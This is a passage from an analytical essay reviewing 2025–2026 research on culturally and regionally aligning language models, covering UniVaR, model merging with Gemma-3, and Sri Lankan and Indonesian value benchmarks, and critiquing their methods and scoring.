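In the thesis, Cahyawijaya proposes a more practical use for UniVaR, checking whether an attempt at value alignment has worked. The team took Phi-2, a small model trained on English, and tuned it with direct preference optimization, a method that needs no separate reward model. They marked Chinese answers from ChatGLM and SeaLLM as better than English answers. At first, Phi-2 was 3.50 units from the English cluster and 9.72 from the Chinese one. After 3,000 training steps, the distances were 8.29 and 5.00.

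The answers changed as well. Before tuning, when asked how important it is that friends and family can rely on you completely, Phi-2 answered "Not very important". After tuning, it called this very important and described family and friends as inseparable. The experiment shows that preference tuning can change the values a model expresses quite quickly. This matters if models have information about local opinion that they do not use by default, as the results of Liu and colleagues suggested.

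However, the target was two models' answers in Chinese, not the views of people in China. Both models had also supplied training data for UniVaR, so the network had already learned to recognize their answers. Some of Phi-2's movement may come from copying their style. For instance, its later advice on an unfunny joke was not to laugh out loud "but laugh in the best way", which does not clearly express Chinese values.

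Others have since used UniVaR as a benchmark despite the ethics statement. *CALM* (Shen, Cai and colleagues, 2026) presents a system meant to make language models culturally aware, and uses the UniVaR data to test its "value reasoning". The system named the right source 23.87 percent of the time, compared with 20.37 percent for UniVaR. It has about 33 billion parameters, some 240 times as many as UniVaR, and it too trains with a loss that groups texts by culture. The higher score shows that CALM is better at telling sources apart, but the test doesn't measure reasoning about values, such as explaining why a family might put harmony ahead of a member's wishes.

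Kim, Hyeon and colleagues (2026), in *VALUEFLOW*, accept the case for many dimensions but object that current models often ignore how values nest inside one another. Caring, for example, is part of benevolence, which belongs to a group of values that go beyond self-interest. They trained their own representation on texts labelled with these hierarchies, and it beat UniVaR by over 20 percent at ranking related values as more similar than unrelated ones. The test favours their system because UniVaR was not trained on the hierarchies. Still, the labels have a practical advantage, because they can show a user that an answer scores high on tradition, for example, and not just that it is far from another answer.

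Kim and colleagues also used human judges to check a separate part of VALUEFLOW, which scores how strongly a text supports or opposes a named value. Twenty-five people compared pairs of texts, and their choices agreed with the system's 85.3 percent of the time. Cahyawijaya and colleagues never tested UniVaR with human judges. The agreement supports the claim that VALUEFLOW's scores measure the named values, but it does not establish that the scores match the values of any particular community.

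*Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) builds a map from World Values Survey respondents' answers, using Schwartz's ten basic values, and then places the models on it. This gives up UniVaR's unnamed dimensions but makes the distance between a model and a group of people meaningful.

In *Too Much Alignment; Not Enough Culture*, Orlowski, Norhashim and Koh (2025) object to using language, nationality or survey values as proxies for culture, and to letting models determine from uneven data what a culturally aligned answer is. They cite Cahyawijaya's work on Cendol and not UniVaR, but both objections apply to UniVaR, whose space is built entirely from models' answers. They borrow an example from the anthropologist Clifford Geertz, in which a wink and a twitch are the same movement of the eyelid and only someone who knows the context can tell them apart. Similarly, they argue, whether an answer is culturally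 appropriate depends on what a particular user meant. They conclude that cultural alignment is not a property of a model, and call for ethnographic study of real conversations.

That conclusion goes too far, because a model's tendencies can be measured even if every conversation is different, and a school choosing a chatbot for thousands of pupils needs to know them. But the criticism identifies something UniVaR would miss. When ChatGPT, answering in Indonesian, told Barkin's friend to put his own preferences first, UniVaR could have placed the reply among ChatGPT's other Indonesian answers, though it took someone who knew Indonesian families to see what was wrong with it.

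## How much should be local, and who decides what local values are

A developer who adapts a model to one region risks making it worse everywhere else. In April 2026, Cahyawijaya and colleagues proposed a way to handle this trade-off, which they call Anthropogenic Regional Adaptation. The developer looks for the model parameters that maximize

$$(1-\alpha)\,Q^{\text{reg}} + \alpha\,Q^{\text{glob}}.$$

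Here $Q^{\text{reg}}$ is the model's score on tests about the region and $Q^{\text{glob}}$ is its score on worldwide tests. The globalization factor α, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much the worldwide score counts. The team tried the idea on models that handle images, with Southeast Asia as the region.

### Merging a regional model with the original

Their method, GG-EZ (for "geographical generalization made easy"), has three stages. The developer first filters a collection of images and text, keeping examples from the region that an automatic quality model scores highly, and adds English instructions translated into ten languages used there. The next stage is to fine-tune a general model on this material. The last is model merging, which averages the parameters of the fine-tuned model and the original:

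$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = \beta\,\theta_{\text{reg}} + (1-\beta)\,\theta_{\text{glob}}$$

If a parameter is 0.50 in the original model and 0.70 in the regional model, then with β = 0.1 it is 0.52 in the merged model. The developer tries several values of β and keeps the one with the highest combined score.

The automatic filter is a poor substitute for local judges. The team tested it on 500 pairs of images that people had already rated, and it scored the better image higher only 44 percent of the time. Ties counted as failures, so the filter may not be worse than chance.

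The main experiment used Gemma-3, a Google model with 27 billion parameters that answers questions about images. The team set α at 0.43.

| Version of Gemma-3 | Regional tests | Worldwide tests | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 56.3 | 63.5 | 59.4 |
| Merged, 10% regional | 63.8 | 64.4 | 64.1 |
| Merged, 50% regional | 57.8 | 56.7 | 57.3 |
| Regional, not merged | 42.2 | 42.1 | 42.2 |

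The original model's combined score is 0.57 × 56.3 + 0.43 × 63.5 = 59.4. Fine-tuning alone greatly lowered scores, even on the regional tests, but mixing a small share of the fine-tuned model into the original produced a model that did better than either.

The merged model's regional score, an average of three tests, rose by 7.5 points, and 6.9 of those came from SEAVQA, a test about pictures of Southeast Asian culture. The model's SEAVQA score rose from 41.0 to 61.7, while it gained 1.7 points on CVQA, a test about photographs from many cultures, and 0.1 on a test about food.

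Part of that gain is probably not cultural knowledge. The original Gemma-3 scored exactly 0 on the SEAVQA questions about Laos, and a version with only 5 percent regional weight scored 66.7. Such a small change is unlikely to have taught the model that much about Laos. The original may have known many of the answers but given them in a form that the scoring program could not read. Something similar may have happened with Vietnam, where the score went from 18.9 to 57.5. The average for the other six countries still rose by about ten points, although the score for the Philippines fell.

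The results on CVQA also suggest that the improvement was more general than regional. The merged model gained an average of 2.5 points in eight languages used in Southeast Asia and 1.7 points in 23 others. Its score rose slightly more in Swahili than in Sundanese.

Culturally grounded data didn't do much for the fine-tuned model either. Before merging, a version fine-tuned on the translated English instructions scored 39.6 on SEAVQA. Adding questions and answers about the region's culture raised this to 41.9, but adding similar material in multiple-choice format lowered it to 21.6, and adding questions about food lowered it to 30.4. The format of the data evidently mattered at least as much as where it came from.

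### Who sets the weight

Native speakers also compared the answers of three versions of Gemma-3, and the team converted their judgements into average ranks, where higher is better. The merged model got 2.22 for the region and 2.42 for the world, and the original got 2.09 and 2.54. With α at 0.43, the merged model wins by 2.31 to 2.29. The two are level when

$$(1-\alpha)(2.22-2.09) = \alpha\,(2.54-2.42),$$

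which gives α = 0.52. Above that, Google's original model wins, so the choice of α decides the result.

The team took 0.43 from the part of the KOF Globalisation Index that measures personal contact across borders, where Southeast Asia averaged 43.4 out of 100 in 2023. A developer who used the world average, 55.8, would keep the original. Using an outside index at least stops developers from picking whichever α makes their model look best. But Cahyawijaya and colleagues also want α to reflect whether a society prefers global or local views, and contact with foreigners is a poor measure of that. Being away from home may make a Filipino nurse in Dubai want a chatbot that understands Manila even more. The region's index fell from 44.3 in 2019 to 39.9 in 2021, presumably because the pandemic had closed borders, and it is hard to see why that would have made anyone want a more local chatbot. Using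 a regional average also gives Singapore and Myanmar the same α.

Indonesian speakers might not choose the merged model. Indonesian raters ranked it last of the three versions, at 2.07, and the unmerged regional model first, at 2.29. Filipino and Thai raters also preferred the unmerged model, though Vietnamese raters ranked it last. On the Indonesian questions in CVQA, the unmerged model scored 21.6, compared with 66.5 for the original. Either the raters cared about something CVQA does not measure, or the unmerged model had trouble with the test's format. In both cases, a developer who relied on the combined score would reject the version Indonesian raters liked best.

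### Regional knowledge and borrowed models

In their abstract, Cahyawijaya and colleagues describe GG-EZ as improving "regional value alignment", but their tests measure knowledge of food, places and customs. For the human comparison, native speakers wrote questions about topics such as clothing, cooking and religious practices, and each question had to be answerable from the picture alone. The team also adapted an image generator, which learned to put cucumber, peanuts and anchovies in a picture of *nasi lemak*, a Malay rice dish. This is a real improvement for people who want such pictures, but it doesn't show whether a model would tell a Malaysian to cut off difficult relatives. The team could have compared answers to value questions before and after merging, for example with UniVaR, but reports no such test.

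The merged model also remains largely Google's, since the original parameters have 90 percent of the weight and the regional model that supplies the other 10 percent also started out as Gemma-3. The percentage doesn't measure cultural influence, because a 5 percent regional share was enough to greatly change the score for Laos. The best regional share also varies, and was 75 percent for SigLIP 2, a smaller Google model that matches images with text. But in every case the developer starts with whatever a foreign company put into the model.

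In a January 2025 study, the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, counted 35 language models made for Southeast Asia between 2020 and 2024. Developers made most of them by fine-tuning a foreign model, because training one from scratch takes far more money and data. Until 2022, all the base models were American. In 2024, a quarter of the new regional models used Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba, so developers trying to avoid Western bias may have introduced Chinese bias instead.

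The researchers at the Carnegie Endowment think that foreign ideas in a base model are very hard to remove. They give the example of Balinese historical writing, which does not separate history from fiction the way Western historians do. A model that has learned history from Western books may present an event as legend when a Balinese text records it as fact. But Cahyawijaya's experiment with Phi-2 changed the values in the model's answers within 3,000 training steps. Perhaps a developer can easily change what a model recommends but not the concepts it uses to describe the world, though neither the Balinese example nor the Phi-2 experiment tests this.

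Training from scratch would not guarantee a local model either. AI Singapore, a national research programme, trained the first version of SEA-LION from scratch, partly to avoid copyrighted text. Only 13 percent of its training data was in Southeast Asian languages, while 64 percent was in English. The regional share was still far larger than Llama 2's, which was under 0.5 percent.

### When local and universal values conflict

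Even a developer with unlimited money and data would have to decide which values count as local. In the UniVaR paper, Cahyawijaya and colleagues list five kinds of human values and preferences:

- high-level ethical principles, such as those in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights
- the values of particular traditions, such as Confucian, Hindu, Islamic or Enlightenment thought
- laws, such as the European Union's data protection rules or Thailand's lèse-majesté law
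- social etiquette and professional practice
- preferences for particular uses, such as empathy in a health assistant

The list illustrates how varied values are but doesn't establish which kind prevails when they conflict. Thailand's lèse-majesté law makes it a crime to insult the monarchy, while the Universal Declaration protects freedom of expression. If a student in Bangkok asked a chatbot for help with an essay criticizing the king, the chatbot would refuse if it followed the law and help if it followed the declaration. Cahyawijaya's wish that models share the values of "the communities they serve" doesn't settle what the chatbot should do, because Thais disagree about the law, and some have gone to prison for breaking it.

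The globalization factor does not settle it either. It can trade a point on a regional test for a point on a worldwide one, but a model must either refuse the student or not. A developer needs some rule for cases like this, and will end up applying one even without stating it. One possible rule is that local values govern etiquette, family life and taste, while basic rights limit what any local law or majority can require. Many governments would reject that rule, and some critics would call it Western.

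The case also shows that a country is too large a unit for defining local values. Value pluralism, the view that a model should be able to represent several legitimate sets of values, applies within countries as well as between them. In two papers from 2026, teams led from the same laboratory at Tianjin University in China try to specify the values of a single country.

### A majority vote on Sri Lankan values

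In *LKValues*, Muthugala, Supryadi and colleagues (2026) asked Sri Lankans which values they endorse. The team took questions from the World Values Survey, Hofstede's questionnaire and the Political Compass, an online political test. To find values these sources missed, they asked seven chatbots, including ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Gemini, what Sri Lankans value, and added 15 of the suggestions. The survey covered 51 values in Sinhala, Tamil and English. It was online for 30 days and drew 205 respondents, fewer than the 385 the team had hoped for. Of those 205, 162 were Sinhalese.

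The team kept the 40 values that more than half of the respondents endorsed. Respect for elders got 97.4 percent. Equality got 52.5 percent, with a margin of error of 5 points, so the survey cannot show whether most Sri Lankans endorse it. The 11 values the team dropped included peace (31.6 percent), democracy (10.7 percent) and opposition to corruption (7.9 percent).

These last results are hard to believe of a country that drove out its president in 2022 after mass protests over the economy and corruption. Muthugala and colleagues warn against taking the results as a measure of how much the values matter. They noticed that respondents cared little about "political freedom" when a question used the term, but more when it described a situation. Yet they still applied a cutoff to the percentages, as if respondents had voted on the values. They also applied it inconsistently. The paper's list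 of keywords for sorting news articles by value includes eight of the 11 rejected values, and one of the sample test questions is labeled "Peace".

GPT-5-Mini then turned Sri Lankan news stories into about 150,000 training examples, each with a short explanation of how an event supports a Sri Lankan value. Google Translate produced the Sinhala versions, and there are no Tamil versions. Because no example shows an event that conflicts with a value, a model trained on them learns to justify whoever acted in the story. In one example, a university calls in the police to deal with a student siege, and the model learns that this supports the value of authority. The students presumably disagreed, and a third of the survey's respondents had not endorsed authority.

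The accompanying test has 1,000 questions. About half are adapted from Sinhala questions based on government school examinations. Gemini wrote the rest, and Sri Lankan students checked them. Each question offers two statements, and the model must say whether the first, the second, both or neither can be justified. One asks how to deal peacefully with a colleague who spreads false rumours about you, and the options are to spread a similar rumour about him or to speak to him privately and calmly. Few people anywhere would find that choice difficult, and Muthugala and colleagues say they are not testing values unique to Sri Lanka.

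Gemma-4, a Google model with no Sri Lankan tuning, scored 95.3 percent, more than any model the team had tuned. Tuning raised a small Qwen model's score from 61.0 to 86.3 percent. Part of that gain came from formatting, since 18 percent of the model's answers were not in the required format before tuning and all of them were afterward. Tuning lowered Aya Expanse's score from 73.4 to 56.9 percent.

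### Indonesians disagree

*Pancasila-Dilemmas* (Supryadi, Irfan and colleagues, 2026) starts from an official statement of national values. Pancasila, Indonesia's state ideology, has five principles: belief in one God, a just and civilized humanity, national unity, democracy guided by wisdom, and social justice. Using an official list avoids the problem of choosing values by survey, but it means the state chose them. The principle of belief in one God excludes atheists, and separatists in Papua reject the principle of national unity.

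GPT-4o picked out dilemmas from headlines in *Kompas*, a large Indonesian news outlet, and wrote a question with four possible actions for each. Two Indonesian-speaking doctoral students checked the questions, and 1,834 remained. The team then recruited 185 Indonesians from eight regions and 17 ethnic groups, and five people answered each question. No answer counts as correct. A model's score on a question is the share of the five who chose the same action, so if three people chose A, one B and one C, a model that chooses A scores 0.6.

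GPT-5.4 did best, with an average of 0.515. Supryadi and colleagues compare this with a "human baseline" of 0.616 and conclude that models fail to capture Indonesian values. But 0.616 is what a model would score by choosing the most popular answer every time, so it is the highest possible score and not the score of a typical Indonesian. The figures for agreement among the respondents allow a fairer comparison. Their Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was about 0.19. If people chose the four options about equally often overall, two of them would agree by chance a quarter of the time, and their actual rate of agreement was about

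$$0.25 + 0.19 \times 0.75 \approx 0.39.$$

GPT-5.4 therefore agreed with a randomly chosen respondent more often than two respondents agreed with each other. The comparison favors GPT-5.4, because a model that tends to pick popular answers will agree with more people than someone with unusual views does. Still, the result is poor evidence that GPT-5.4's answers differ from Indonesians' views.

The scoring also works against pluralism. The test preserves the disagreement among Indonesians, but a model scores highest by always choosing the most common answer. In the example with the 3–1–1 split, a model that always chooses A scores 0.6, while one that gave each answer as often as people did would average 0.6² + 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.44.

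Regional training made little difference. Sahabat-AI, an Indonesian model built on Google's Gemma-2, scored 0.490, compared with 0.484 for Gemma-2 itself. AI Singapore also built the newer SEA-LION models in the test on foreign models, either Gemma or Qwen, and the version based on Gemma-3 scored practically the same as plain Gemma-3. Asking models to answer as a citizen guided by Pancasila, the state ideology, raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's score from 0.425 to 0.504 but slightly lowered the scores of most other large commercial models. Supryadi and colleagues suspect that these models understand Pancasila poorly. Another possible explanation is that Indonesians don't consult Pancasila when they face a dilemma.

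When the team removed the four options and let models write their own answers, most models proposed cooperative solutions over 75 percent of the time. People's answers were spread more evenly among cooperating, avoiding the conflict, insisting on the rules and other approaches. The comparison is unfair because the people had to choose from GPT-4o's list, which usually offered four different approaches, while the models could write anything. If the difference is real, it would matter to someone like Barkin's friend, because the best advice for them might sometimes be to say nothing for a while.

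*Pancasila-Dilemmas* captures disagreement within a country much better than *LKValues* because it records all five answers, not only the majority's. Agreement was lowest on national unity. But five people per question are too few to show which groups disagree, and the paper does not break the answers down by religion, region or ethnic group. A developer could learn that Indonesians are divided over a dilemma, but not whether, for example, Papuans and Javanese take different sides.

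Muthugala and colleagues mention a 2024 alternative, Modular Pluralism, which combines models tuned to different communities without averaging them into one national profile. This could work for a family dispute, where a chatbot can describe what a Minangkabau family and a Javanese family might each expect and leave the choice to the user. It would not help the student in Bangkok, because the chatbot must either help with the essay or refuse.
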